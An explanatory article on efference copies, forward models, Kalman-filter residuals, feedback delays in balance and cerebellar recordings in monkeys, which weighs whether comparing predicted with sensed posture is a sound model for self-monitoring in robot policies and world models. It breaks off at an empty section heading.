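# Comparing expected with perceived posture as a model for self-monitoring in AI systems

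## Efference copies, forward models and the argument from posture to AI

An animal or a machine can monitor itself by predicting the result of each action and comparing the prediction with what it senses. Balance is a well-studied case. Suppose one person leans forward on purpose, and someone pushes another person forward by the same amount at the same speed. The inner ear detects rotation with the semicircular canals, and tilt and straight-line acceleration with the otolith organs. In both people, these sensors send the brain much the same signal. Laurens and Angelaki (2017), in *A unified internal model theory to resolve the paradox*, cite recordings in which the nerve fibres leaving the inner ear respond alike to movements an animal makes and movements an experimenter imposes. The pushed person may also feel a hand on their back, but a person tipped forward by a lurching train would not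 have that clue.

Yet the pushed person needs a quick counter-movement, while the person who chose to lean needs no correction. Manzari (2026) explains in *From Reflexes to Prediction* that if postural reflexes responded to every self-made signal, they would oppose voluntary movement, while a brain that ignored unexpected signals would miss slips, trips and pushes. The information that distinguishes the two cases must come from outside the sensors. The leaning person's brain already has it because it issued the command to lean.

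Reafference is sensory input that an animal causes by its own action, and exafference is input that the outside world causes. The same sense organ can receive both. As Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021) point out in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, a gravity sensor may register a tilt caused by the animal's own swimming or by a wave. An efference copy is an internal copy of an outgoing motor command, which goes to other parts of the brain while the command itself goes to the muscles. A forward model predicts the result of an action from the current state of the body. The comparator is the part of the system that subtracts this prediction from the sensed result. The difference is called the residual, or more usually in neuroscience, the sensory prediction error. It is close to zero when a person leans on purpose and about as large as the push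 when a person is pushed.

The brain needs a forward model because it cannot compare an efference copy directly with signals from the inner ear. A command to lean is a pattern of muscle activity, while the inner ear senses head motion, and does so imperfectly because the signal from the canals fades noticeably during turns that last a second or more. The forward model translates the command into the signal that the canals should produce, including this fading. Laurens and Angelaki simulated a brain without a model of its own canals and found that even a flawless voluntary head turn produced a spurious mismatch.

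### The experiments of 1950

Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the nineteenth century that the brain must take account of its own commands to the eye muscles, because the world seems to move when a person presses on their eyeball but not when they move their eyes normally. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* lists Bell, Purkinje and von Uexküll as other forerunners. A German and an American laboratory independently introduced the modern terms in 1950.

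Physiologists studying reflexes had usually asked what movement a given stimulus produces. In Germany, von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) reversed this question in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("the reafference principle"). In a passage that Hoffmann (2018) translates, they started from the outgoing command and asked what the nervous system does with the sensory input that the command causes.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's best-known case was a fly. When the whole scene drifts to the right, a fly turns right to follow it, which keeps its view steady. When the fly itself turns left, the scene also drifts right across its eyes, but the fly does not turn back. To test whether movement simply switches the reflex off, they twisted a fly's head through 180 degrees about its long axis and fixed it there with wax, which swapped left and right in its vision. If movement switched the reflex off, the fly should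 have moved as before. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) recounts that it instead circled continuously in whichever direction it had first set off. In darkness it moved almost normally.

The circling makes sense if the brain subtracts an expected drift from the actual one. A fly turning left expects the scene to drift right. With its head inverted, the scene drifts left, so the subtraction adds to the drift instead of cancelling it. The reflex then turns the fly further left, which produces more leftward drift. In later terms, the fly's forward model was still fitted to an upright head. The founding experiment on efference copies therefore also showed a wrong prediction driving a correction that increased the error.

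Roger Sperry rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180 degrees and covered the other with foil, and the fish swam in circles. He coined the term "corollary discharge" for the internal signal that accompanies a motor command, then removed parts of the nervous system to find out where that signal combined with the visual signal. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the optic tectum (a visual area of the midbrain) that received input from the rotated eye. Removing the inner-ear organs, the forebrain or the cerebellum had no effect. Strictly, a corollary discharge is any motor-related signal that influences sensory processing, and an efference copy is the kind that is subtracted from the sensory signal, but many authors use the terms interchangeably.

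### What the righting reflex compares

The righting reflex brings the head, and then the rest of the body, back into position when something tips them out of it. Signals from the inner ear, eyes, skin and muscles supply the perceived posture. Roughly, the cerebellum, the densely folded structure at the back of the brain, compares this with the expected posture and corrects the difference. A common description wrongly says that the sensory signals create an efference copy. The copy comes from the outgoing motor command, and when something tips a passive body, there is no command for that movement to copy.

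Fukutomi and Carlson describe a clear example in the dogfish, a small shark that feels the flow of water through sensory cells along its sides. When the fish swims, nerve fibres from its brain fire and inhibit the cells, which keeps the fish's own motion from overwhelming them. The fibres did not fire when an experimenter moved the fish.

When someone is pushed, their expected posture is the one their current motor commands would maintain. Standing still takes continuous muscle activity, and a forward model that receives commands to hold the body upright, and none to tilt it, predicts no rotation. In Laurens and Angelaki's mathematical model, the predicted rotation during an imposed movement is zero, so all the sensed rotation counts as error.

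Powers (2010) reports in *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory* that von Holst observed fish holding themselves vertically or on their sides. When something displaced them, their reflexes restored that posture rather than the normal one. A reflex with a fixed upright reference would have turned them upright, so the reference must change with the commanded posture.

Powers also disagrees with von Holst about where the residual goes. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt sent it upward, to higher centres, as information about events in the outside world. In control theory, the engineering of systems such as thermostats that hold a quantity at a set value, the same difference goes outward to the muscles and drives the correction. A nervous system could do both, and so could an artificial agent, which might use the residual as an alarm or as a steering signal. Steering is more demanding because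 the signal must have the right direction and roughly the right size, as well as occur at the right moments.

How the body leaves one posture to begin a movement is less settled. *Down regulation of vestibular balance stabilizing mechanisms* contrasts two theories. In optimal feedback control theory, the brain first reduces how strongly sensory feedback drives the muscles, then increases it again for the new movement. In referent control theory, the brain gradually shifts the orientation that the reflexes maintain, so the reflexes that held the body still now move it. Von Holst's results with fish fit the second theory more naturally, but they do not rule out the first.

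Perceived posture is also an estimate, so either side of the comparison can be wrong. *Human Postural Control* cites experiments that used muscle vibration and similar techniques to give people a false sense of where their head or limbs were. Their automatic balance reactions followed the illusory position rather than the real one.

Righting does not strictly require an efference copy either. Jékely and colleagues explain that when a comb jelly tilts, a small weight presses on groups of cilia and changes how fast they beat. The change spreads to the swimming plates and turns the animal back. This loop works without distinguishing tilts the animal caused from tilts it did not. An efference copy becomes useful when an animal must keep its balance and move on purpose at the same time.

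### Prediction, residual and visible failure

This arrangement can detect an error only after sensory feedback arrives, so it is slower than it may seem. When a hand starts to lift a wet glass, the forward model predicts how the glass should press on the fingertips, but there is no feedback yet to compare with the prediction. A residual can exist only once the glass starts to slide and the skin registers the movement. If no correction follows, the glass drops and an onlooker sees it. Zhang and Deng (2026) report in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of what robot designers might borrow from the nervous system, that touch reflexes correct a grip within about 75 milliseconds, faster than any correction that vision could drive.

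Comparing expected with perceived posture can therefore reveal an error before it causes a visible failure. The comparison still has to wait for sensed feedback, which is one of the two terms in the subtraction, so no comparator can detect an unforeseen slip before a sensor has registered it.

A prediction can still be useful on its own before the movement starts. If the forward model predicts a fall, the agent can abandon the plan. But this check uses the model to test the plan and doesn't test the model itself. If the model has no information about the water on the glass, it will predict a secure grip, and the error will show up only in the residual.

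### Policies and world models

In machine learning, a policy is the part of a learned agent that chooses actions. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model as their policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. According to Zhang and Deng, such a network nearly always outputs target positions for the joints or the gripper, at a rate of 5 to 50 targets per second. A separate stack of fast controllers turns each target into motor force. Because one pass through a large network takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, many policies choose a short sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk, which typically lasts half a second to two seconds. The policy takes in no new sensor data while the robot executes these actions. If somebody bumps the arm in that time, the fast controllers push it back toward the commanded positions, whether or not that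 is sensible.

A world model is a learned forward model of an agent's environment, though engineers use the term loosely. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that it has covered everything from video predictors to implicit structures inside large policies. A standard world model takes the current state or observation and an action, and predicts the next state or a sequence of states. The definition in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) also includes changes that the environment undergoes by itself. The residual is therefore what the model failed to predict, which is often but not always the same as what the outside world caused. For example, a conveyor belt moves independently of the robot, but a good world model will predict its motion, so the belt will leave no residual.

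*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) classes a vision-language-action model as mainly a policy. On its own, such a network has a command to copy and nothing that turns the copy into an expectation. With a world model beside it, the parts line up with the biological ones:

| In the nervous system | In a learned agent |
|---|---|
| Motor command | Action that the policy chooses |
| Efference copy | The same action, as an input to the world model |
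| Forward model | World model |
| Sensory feedback | Next camera image, force reading or other observation |
| Comparator | Routine that subtracts the predicted observation from the actual one |

The match is looser than it looks in the table. A computer can easily copy an action, but the action is usually a target position, and the controllers downstream set how hard the motors push to reach it. Zhang and Deng note that the policy neither observes that step nor represents it in its output. A copy of the robot's action therefore gives a predictor the arm's target position but not the force used to reach it, which the world model can infer only if it has learned how the controllers behave.

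### The argument in five premises

People who take posture as a template for AI hold that an agent can notice and correct its own errors, before anyone outside has to, by comparing predicted with observed results. The argument needs five premises:

1. The cerebellum predicts, from motor commands, what the senses should report about the orientation of the head and body.
2. The residual drives a correction before an outside observer sees a failure.
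3. Learned agents have the same parts, or engineers can supply them.
4. The residual tracks the failures that matter.
5. The forward model is calibrated, or the agent or its designers can detect its miscalibration.

A miscalibrated forward model is one that makes biased predictions, or one that states too much or too little uncertainty about them.

*The Forward Model* (Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea, 2021) offers an anatomical argument for premise 1. The cerebellum receives both motor commands from the cortex and sensory feedback from the body, which makes it a good candidate for the comparator. Anatomy can't establish more than that, and recordings of single neurons during active and imposed head movements are stronger evidence. Sperry's fish kept circling without a cerebellum, which shows that other parts of a brain can also make such comparisons. This does little to weaken the argument from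 posture to AI, because engineers want to copy the computation, wherever in the brain it happens.

Premise 2 combines two steps, detecting a mismatch and correcting it. In the standard theory of the cerebellum, as *Cerebellar Contributions to Action and Cognition* (2025) presents it, a mismatch activates climbing fibres, a special class of input whose signal both triggers corrective action and changes the forward model for next time. Correction is harder than it sounds because the mismatch is in sensory terms, and *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) stresses that the nervous system must still convert it into a change to each element of the motor command. Similarly, a robot can detect that its camera image differs from the forecast before it has worked out which joint to move.

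The proposal behind premise 3 is already explicit in robotics. Zhang and Deng propose, as a hypothesis to test, placing a cerebellum-like predictor beside the policy to forecast the consequence of each command and recalibrate itself from its own errors. Pezzulo and colleagues give a reason for caution, which is that current systems learn mostly from data that other people selected and curated, and act for themselves only late in training and for a short time, whereas animals build their models by acting from the start. A world model trained this way may predict how objects move much better than it predicts what the robot's own motors do.

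The analogy is most likely to mislead at premise 4, because a residual measures surprise rather than harm. A diver who steps off a board falls just as predicted, so the residual is small. A cyclist helped along by an unexpected tailwind has a larger residual but nothing to correct. In balance, surprise and harm usually go together because an unexpected tilt is usually dangerous, but an AI agent that carried out the wrong task exactly as it predicted would have no residual.

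The trouble with premise 5 is that a single comparison does not show whether the body was disturbed or the forward model is wrong. A sudden push on a body with a good forward model can produce the same residual as an ordinary step by a body with a bad one. The right response is to move the body in the first case and to change the model in the second.

A learned model can also be wrong in a way that makes the residual smaller. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) starts from the finding that people barely feel their own tickling, presumably because they predict it, and feel it more when something disrupts the link between the action and the touch. The researchers held a starting state and an observed future fixed, changed only the action given to a world model, and measured the prediction error. By analogy, a mismatched action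 should have raised the error, but in their example it lowered the error, even though the two actions had visibly different physical outcomes when carried out from the same starting state. An agent that relied on this comparison would have preferred the action that took it further from its goal.

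## How a residual is computed and how early it can arrive

A raw difference between expected and sensed posture is hard to act on. Both the prediction and the sensor are imprecise, so a difference of 2 degrees might come from a push or from noise. Even after a definite push, it is unclear how much of the difference is real. The Kalman filter, a set of equations that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, deals with both problems. Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, describe it as estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements while keeping the average squared error as small as possible. *The otolith vermis*, a review of the rear part of the cerebellum's midline, connects the Kalman filters used in aerospace engineering with the theory that the brain models its own head motion. Laurens and Angelaki's model of head movement is itself a Kalman filter.

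### The calculation in one dimension

Take a single quantity, the angle at which a person leans. The filter keeps a best estimate of the angle and a variance, which is the average squared error to expect in that estimate. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Predict the state. The forward model adds the commanded change to the last estimate. The variance of this prediction, P, is the variance of the last estimate plus an allowance, Q, for disturbances that no model could foresee.
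2. Predict the sensor reading. For a sensor that measures the angle directly, this is simply the predicted angle.
3. Subtract. The residual is r = z − p, where z is the actual reading and p the predicted one.
4. Scale the residual by its expected spread. If the sensor's errors have variance R and are independent of the prediction's errors, the two variances add up to S = P + R. The scaled residual is r / √S.
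5. Correct the estimate. The gain is K = P / (P + R), and the corrected estimate is the predicted angle plus K × r. Its variance is (1 − K) × P.

Suppose an upright person commands a lean of 10 degrees and the forward model correctly predicts 10. A push then adds 4 degrees, so the body leans 14 degrees, and the sensor reads exactly 14. Prediction and sensor each have a variance of 1, so each is typically wrong by about a degree. The residual is 14 − 10 = 4 degrees. Its expected variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its expected spread is √2, or about 1.41 degrees. Dividing the residual by that spread gives its scaled size, 4 / √2 = 2.83. The gain is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so the corrected estimate is 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 degrees.

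The estimate is still 2 degrees short of the true lean because the filter cannot separate sensor noise from the rest of the residual. When the prediction and the sensor have equal variances, the estimate moves halfway from the prediction to the reading. In the two extremes Welch and Bishop give, the estimate approaches the reading as the sensor's noise shrinks to zero, and approaches the prediction as the prediction's variance shrinks to zero. Laurens and Angelaki's simulated brain is near the first extreme. Its gain from the canal signal to the estimate of head rotation is 0.94, which in the one-dimensional formula means the prediction's variance is about fifteen times the sensor's. An imposed rotation therefore enters the estimate almost in full.

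The filter corrects the estimate of the lean, which a controller then uses to move the body. A controller set to hold the lean at 10 degrees would respond to an estimate of 12 by moving the body back 2 degrees. That is half the correction the push requires, and the controller would make the rest as further readings came in.

Welch and Bishop explain that engineers can usually measure the variance of the sensor's noise in advance, but that the variance allowed for disturbances is harder to set because nobody observes the true state directly. A fairly poor model can still give acceptable results if its designer sets that second variance high enough and the sensors are good.

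### Setting an alarm

If nobody pushes, and the errors follow a bell curve, the scaled residual goes beyond 2.58 in one direction or the other in only 1% of readings. An alarm with that threshold would have caught the push in the example, where the scaled residual was 2.83, but with little to spare. Over many identical pushes, errors in the prediction and the sensor would scatter the scaled residual around 2.83 with a spread of 1. One reading would catch the push about 60% of the time. Changing the threshold exchanges missed pushes for false alarms:

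| Alarm threshold | False alarms per reading | Chance that one reading catches the 4-degree push |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 5% | 81% |
| 2.58 | 1% | 60% |
| 3.29 | 0.1% | 32% |

Even a 1% false-alarm rate per reading would give an agent about one false alarm every second if it took 100 readings a second.

Each later reading helps less than the one before, because the filter absorbs the push into its estimate. Suppose random disturbances add a variance of 0.5 between readings. The variance of the corrected estimate then rises from 0.5 back to 1 before each new reading, so the gain stays at 0.5. If the body stays at 14 degrees, the average residual falls from 4 degrees to 2 and then to 1 as the estimate catches up. The second reading on its own would set off the alarm only about 12% of the time. Even an alarm that combined all the readings with the best possible weights would catch only about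 75% of such pushes at the same false-alarm rate.

A push that doesn't set off the alarm still changes the estimate, because the gain applies to every residual, however small. An agent that uses its residuals to guide its actions can therefore correct errors without reporting them.

### Finding faults in machines

Engineers use the same residual to find faults. They run a model of a pump, an engine or an aircraft alongside the real one, give it the same commands and monitor the differences between their outputs. While the machine is healthy and the model accurate, the residuals average zero, have about the expected spread and show no pattern from one reading to the next. A leaking valve shifts the average away from zero, and a worn sensor may widen the spread.

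Navigation software often applies the test to each incoming measurement. If a satellite position fix is too many spreads away from the predicted position, the software discards the fix and continues from the prediction. In the leaning example, this rule would discard the reading of 14 degrees and leave the estimate at 10, which is correct if the sensor is broken but wrong if there was a push. The residual alone doesn't distinguish the two, and a forward model that underestimated the lean by 4 degrees would produce the same residual with nobody pushing. If a second sensor of a different kind also reads about 14, a broken sensor becomes an unlikely explanation.

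Slow faults are harder to catch than sudden ones. Suppose the person stands still and the sensor drifts by 0.1 degrees with every reading. With a gain of 0.5, the estimate follows the drift closely, and the average residual settles at 0.2 degrees, while the alarm threshold is about 3.6. After 100 readings the estimate is about 10 degrees wrong, but the residuals have looked almost normal. Adding up the residuals would eventually expose the drift, but the chance of detection would reach 60%, the chance that a single reading gives for the push, only after about 400 readings, when the sensor would be off by 40 degrees.

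### How late the feedback arrives

In a body, unlike in these examples, the sensor reading takes time to arrive. Boebinger, Payne and colleagues (2024), in *Precise cortical contributions to sensorimotor feedback control during reactive balance*, had 17 young adults stand on a platform that slid backward at unpredictable moments. The first burst of activity in a calf muscle came about 100 milliseconds after the platform moved, early enough to suggest that circuits below the cortex produced it. Later activity, from about 150 milliseconds, may include a contribution from the cortex, and a distinct second burst between 200 and 300 milliseconds grew as the platform moved further and faster. Scalp electrodes picked up a peak at 137 milliseconds that many researchers interpret as the cortex registering an error, but this peak came too late to have caused the first burst.

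Muscle activity then takes time to become force. *Aspects of Dynamic Balance Responses* cites an experiment with similar platform movements in which the pressure under the feet began to shift actively at about 130 milliseconds. For standing as a whole, *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays* (Rasman, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) puts the delay between leg-muscle commands and the resulting feedback at up to about 100 to 160 milliseconds. *Age-related impairments and influence of visual feedback when learning to stand* puts the delay another 10 to 30 milliseconds higher for older adults.

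Boebinger and colleagues reproduced much of the muscle activity without a forward model. They added weighted values of the displacement, velocity and acceleration of the body's centre of mass, then delayed the sum. This accounted for 82% of the variation in muscle activity after the smallest platform movements and 60% after the largest. Adding a second, slower loop raised these figures to 86% and 70%. The result is compatible with a comparator, because all the movement a person senses while trying to stand still is residual. For the same reason, the experiment can't show that the brain subtracts a prediction.

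### Why delay can topple a standing body

A standing body behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum that pivots at the ankles. The further it leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. If the feedback is late, the muscles respond to how the body was leaning earlier. A forceful correction may arrive when the body is already swinging back, and speed up the swing instead of stopping it. The next correction is larger, and the sway grows. A gentler correction avoids this, but if it is too gentle, the body falls over.

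For small leans, gravity accelerates the body away from upright at c times the lean angle, where c depends on the body's weight, height and inertia. The strength of the correction, p, must be greater than c, but the delay, τ, also sets an upper limit on p. *Demonstration of the sensitivity of the Smith predictor to parameter uncertainties* (Hajdu and Insperger, 2014) gives p = (c + ω²) cos(ωτ) as the boundary beyond which sway grows, where ω is the frequency of the sway. For slow sway this is close to c + ω²(1 − cτ²/2), which is greater than c only if cτ² is less than 2. If the delay exceeds √(2/c), a controller that uses only the delayed lean and its rate of change therefore cannot keep the body up at any setting.

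*Learning an Intermittent Control Strategy for Postural Balancing* uses a pendulum with a mass of 60 kilograms, a centre of mass 1 metre above the ankle and a moment of inertia of 60 kg m². These values give c = 9.8 per second squared and a longest tolerable delay of about 450 milliseconds. Natural delays account for 100 to 160 milliseconds of that, which leaves room for roughly 290 to 350 more. In the models Rasman and colleagues cite, the limit on added delay is about 300 to 340 milliseconds.

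That figure applies to a body held up by delayed force alone. Real ankles are also somewhat springy, so they resist a lean immediately. If this springiness cancels 80% of gravity's pull, as in the same pendulum study, the limit rises to about a second. Natural delays are therefore well within what feedback can handle in quiet standing, but they still restrict how forcefully the body can correct itself.

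Rasman and colleagues tested the limit directly. They strapped people to a motorised backboard that rotated the whole body according to the force of their feet on a plate, and added a delay between the force and the movement. This delayed the effect of the ankles' springiness along with everything else. A lean of more than 6 degrees forward or 3 degrees backward counted as a fall. With an added delay of 20 milliseconds, all 13 participants stayed up for a minute. With 200 milliseconds or more, all of them fell at least once.

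The same formula suggests that adding inertia would also help. A body with more inertia falls more slowly, so c is smaller and the tolerable delay is longer. Doubling the inertia while leaving gravity's pull unchanged would extend that delay by about 40%. Belzner, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Data and code for "Robotic manipulation of human bipedalism"*, found that reducing a simulated body's inertia disrupted balance much as an extra 200-millisecond delay did. They then gave ten new participants the same delay together with more inertia and more viscosity, which resists movement like a brake. UBC (2025), where the researchers built the simulator, reports that sway decreased by as much as 80% and most participants did not fall.

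### Using a forward model before the feedback returns

A controller can estimate the body's current posture and use that estimate without waiting for the senses to confirm it. It starts from the latest sensed posture, which may be 150 milliseconds old, and uses the forward model to predict how all the commands issued since then have changed it.

The engineer Otto Smith published an early design of this kind, the Smith predictor, in 1957. It contains a forward model of the machine and a separate model of the delay. The forward model sends its current prediction straight to the controller. The delay model holds a copy of that prediction until the matching sensor reading is due, and the comparator then subtracts the copy from the reading. The controller acts on the current prediction plus this late residual.

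The prediction has to be delayed before it is compared with the sensory signal, because the signal describes an earlier posture. Suppose a person leans at 20 degrees per second and the signal takes 150 milliseconds to arrive. When the body reaches 10 degrees, the arriving signal indicates 7. Subtracting the current prediction would give a residual of −3 degrees, even though the movement went as planned. Subtracting the prediction for 150 milliseconds earlier gives zero. If the assumed delay is wrong by 50 milliseconds, a false residual of 1 degree remains, or 2 degrees at twice the speed.

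Miall, Weir and colleagues (1993), in *Is the cerebellum a Smith predictor?*, proposed that the cerebellum contains both models, and that the late residual corrects the current movement and also trains the forward model. They suggested that there are at least two such predictors. One, in the outer part of the cerebellum, would predict outcomes in visual or body-centred terms, and another, nearer the middle, would predict them in motor terms.

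Later experiments on arm movements fit the proposal. Popa and Ebner (2019), in *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors*, cite one in which a magnetic pulse briefly disrupted the cerebellum. The resulting errors were consistent with the cerebellum predicting the arm's state about 130 milliseconds ahead. They also describe recordings from monkeys that tracked a moving target by hand. About 70% of the recorded Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, carried signals related to both upcoming and past movement. In one cell, firing was related to hand velocity about 120 milliseconds later and, with the opposite sign, to hand velocity about 200 milliseconds earlier. A subtraction requires opposite signs, but the recordings do not establish that the cell performs one.

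Engineers generally hold that Smith's original design works only for systems that are stable on their own, and a standing body isn't. Its forward model runs on from its own past predictions, so when a body is falling, any small gap between the simulated fall and the real one keeps growing. Hajdu and Insperger found settings that did stabilise an unstable system, but only with an internal model so inaccurate that the controller was in effect using plain delayed feedback. Later designs restart the prediction from the latest sensed state and simulate only the length of the delay, and these can stabilise an unstable system. If the cerebellum uses a Smith predictor for balance, it is probably closer to one of these later designs.

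People can also learn to balance with a new delay. Rasman and colleagues trained 16 participants for 100 minutes over five days with an added delay of 400 milliseconds, longer than simple feedback was predicted to handle. Participants stayed within the sway limits 64% of the time at first and 97% by the end, though they still swayed far more than normal. Twelve of them returned three months later and managed 88% in their first minute. The backboard may have contributed to this success, because it supported people at the limits and prevented the steps and falls that would have interrupted practice.

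The training also changed which movements participants felt were their own. They pressed a button whenever their body seemed to move unexpectedly. Before training, they noticed an added delay 70% of the time when it reached 147 milliseconds. After training, it had to reach 192 milliseconds for them to notice it as often. Late feedback from their own movements had at first felt like somebody else moving them. A comparator with the wrong delay model would also classify that feedback as externally caused. Rasman and colleagues conclude that the brain had learned to expect the late feedback, although they did not test which kind of controller it used.

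### Acting on a prediction and acting on a residual

The second premise of the argument from posture is that the residual drives a correction before an outside observer sees a failure. This is possible only if the failure develops slowly enough compared with the feedback delay. Suppose a push sets the earlier 60-kilogram pendulum, without springy ankles, tipping forward from upright at 10 degrees per second. With no correction, it would pass 6 degrees after about 440 milliseconds. The first muscle burst comes at 100 milliseconds, when the lean is about 1 degree, and the force under the feet begins to change at 130 milliseconds, when the lean is about 1.3 degrees, so there is time to recover. A push five times as hard carries the body past 6 degrees in about 117 milliseconds, before the corrective force begins. A better forward model would not help, because no command caused the push and no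 sensory signal about it has had time to take effect.

Acting on a prediction avoids the wait, as when a person braces their legs before lifting a box they expect to be heavy. But as with the wet glass, only the residual can reveal a surprise. If the box turns out to be empty, the bracing tips the person backward.

The two methods therefore work best together, but prediction cannot make up for slow feedback when surprises are common. Rasman and colleagues note that controllers that use a model of the body can in theory keep it standing with delays of more than 500 milliseconds, but that this ability declines quickly as outside disturbances grow. A robot policy that takes in no new sensor data during a half-second action chunk may take several times longer than a standing person to respond to a push, unless a separate monitor checks the sensors in the meantime.

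## What the cerebellum compares when the head moves

The argument from posture first assumes that the cerebellum uses motor commands to predict sensory signals about the orientation of the head and body. To test this, researchers record from single neurons while an animal turns its head on purpose, while an apparatus turns the head in the same way, and while the animal tries to turn its head but something holds it still. A neuron that carries the difference between predicted and actual sensory signals should respond strongly to the imposed turn and weakly to the voluntary one. A neuron that carries the motor command, or a prediction made from it, should respond even when the head can't move.

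Kathleen Cullen and colleagues have made these comparisons in four studies, each with two rhesus monkeys. The evidence therefore comes from one laboratory and few animals, though from dozens of neurons in each region.

### Neurons that respond mainly to imposed motion

Brooks and Cullen (2013), in *The primate cerebellum selectively encodes unexpected self-motion*, recorded from 41 neurons in the front part of the fastigial nucleus. This cluster of cells deep in the cerebellum sends signals to the brainstem and spinal cord that help control posture. The researchers measured each neuron's sensitivity, which is the number of extra spikes per second for every degree per second of rotation.

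Of the neurons, 21 responded to signals from the inner ear alone and followed the motion of the head. Their average sensitivity was 0.32 for imposed motion and 0.13 for voluntary motion. The other 20 combined signals from the inner ear and the neck muscles to follow the motion of the body, with averages of 0.31 and 0.11. Brooks and Cullen reported an overall reduction of about 70%.

To test whether a general damping of the senses during movement caused the reduction, the researchers rotated the monkeys back and forth on a turntable while the monkeys also moved their heads and bodies voluntarily. The neurons responded to the turntable's motion as strongly as when it was the only motion, and about 70% less to the motion the monkeys added. A push during a voluntary movement should therefore still reach the postural reflexes at full strength.

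When a restraint stopped the monkeys from turning towards a target, their fastigial neurons kept firing at their resting rate. The force of their necks against the restraint confirmed that they were trying to turn. A comparator should have produced a large negative residual, because the monkeys expected a turn and sensed none.

Brooks and Cullen contrast this with electric fish, which sense their surroundings with electric discharges. A cerebellum-like structure in these fish cancels the signal that their own discharge causes, and the cancelling signal appears even without a discharge. The monkeys' fastigial neurons showed no such leftover signal.

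### Putting a load on the head

If the reduction in response depends on a prediction, it should disappear when the prediction becomes wrong and return once the animal has learned a new one. Brooks, Carriot and Cullen (2015), in *Learning to expect the unexpected*, tested this by changing the head movement that a motor command produced. Monkeys turned their heads between two targets 50 degrees apart for juice. After at least 20 normal turns, a motor began to resist the head with a force proportional to its speed, set to halve the peak speed at first. The load stayed on for more than 60 turns. Late in this period, the researchers switched it off without warning for single turns, called catch trials, and they later removed it permanently.

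| Stage | Peak head speed in one session (degrees per second) | Average sensitivity of 21 fastigial neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed turns | Similar to voluntary turns | 0.35 |
| Voluntary turns before the load | 173 | 0.10 |
| First turns with the load | 64 | 0.28 |
| Turns 46 to 50 with the load | 161 | 0.09 |
| Catch trials | 281 | 0.33 |
| First turns after the load was gone | 274 | 0.35 |
| Last turns after the load was gone | Back to normal | 0.05 |

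When the load was applied, the neurons responded to the monkey's own movement much as they did to an imposed one. The difference between the two responses, 0.28 and 0.35, was not statistically significant. Within about 50 turns, the monkeys had recovered nearly all their head speed and the neurons' response had returned to its usual low level.

The catch trials show that the monkeys had learned a new command and were not just pushing until they reached the target. With the load suddenly gone, the stronger command moved the head far too fast, an after-effect that people also show in similar experiments. The neurons again responded as if something else had moved the head.

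Brooks and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the error in head speed and the neurons' sensitivity to compare how quickly they changed. The time constant, which is the number of turns in which the remaining change shrinks to about 37%, was 34 turns for the error and 24 for the sensitivity. After the researchers removed the load for good, the time constants were 21 and 16. Neither pair differed significantly, but the standard errors were 7 or 8 turns, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The data are consistent with a neural signal that follows the error in behaviour, but they do not establish that the signal drives the learning.

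Brooks and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 neurons of the vestibular nuclei, the brainstem centres that relay the inner ear's signals to the spinal cord. The neurons' sensitivity was 0.46 for imposed turns and 0.13 for voluntary ones. When the load was added, sensitivity to voluntary turns rose to 0.46, then fell with a time constant of 32 turns. Postural reflexes therefore receive a signal that adjusts to a new load within minutes.

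### Why the response is not a simple subtraction

In the 2015 study, the response during the first loaded turns matched the head's actual speed rather than the residual, which is the actual speed minus the expected speed. The head moved at 64 degrees per second when the monkey had reason to expect about 173, so the residual was −109. One neuron's firing rate changed by 0.43 spikes per second for each degree per second of imposed motion. If it had carried the residual, it would have fired about 47 spikes per second below its resting rate. The recorded response was instead about 28 spikes per second above the resting rate, which matches an imposed turn at 64 degrees per second.

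In the catch trials, the head moved at 281 degrees per second when recent experience predicted about 161. A response to the difference of 120 degrees per second would have added about 52 spikes per second, while a response to an imposed turn at the full speed would have added about 121. The recordings again matched the response expected for the full speed.

Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons "do not explicitly encode the difference" between expected and actual input. They propose that some comparison controls how strongly the neurons respond to the sensed motion. When the prediction fails, most or all of the sensory signal gets through, whether the head moved slower or faster than predicted.

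Laurens and Angelaki reached a similar conclusion through modelling. Their Kalman filter, which can only add, subtract and multiply by fixed gains, could not reproduce the load experiment. They suggest that when the neck's sensed position doesn't match the intended one, a gate outside the filter stops the copy of the motor command from reaching it until the brain has relearned what the command does.

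This gate would also account for the other results. When a turntable moves the whole monkey, the neck still moves as intended, so the filter keeps cancelling the voluntary part of the sensory signal. When a restraint stops the neck, the gate removes the prediction, and the neurons have no sensory signal to respond to because the head isn't rotating. But the gate can't simply switch on and off, because the response to the load faded gradually over dozens of turns.

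This result fits poorly with the second premise, that the residual drives a correction. Suppose a monkey turns its head to the right and a load slows it. The neurons signal an imposed turn to the right, and a reflex opposing that turn would slow the head even more. A true residual would point to the left, and a reflex opposing it would help the head along. Brooks and colleagues note that reflexes driven by the neurons' response would be counterproductive against a lasting load, and that the fading of the response removes them. In this experiment, then, the signal could show that the prediction had failed, but its direction was wrong for correcting the movement.

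Some other error signals in the cerebellum also seem to lack a direction, though this may depend on the task or the part of the cerebellum. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* (Hull, 2020) reviews recordings of climbing fibres, the inputs that carry error signals in the standard theory. In two studies of mice that had learned to act for a reward, these fibres became more active when an expected reward didn't arrive. But in mice that had learned to expect a puff of air to the eye, they became less active when the puff didn't come.

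### The anterior vermis as the source of the prediction

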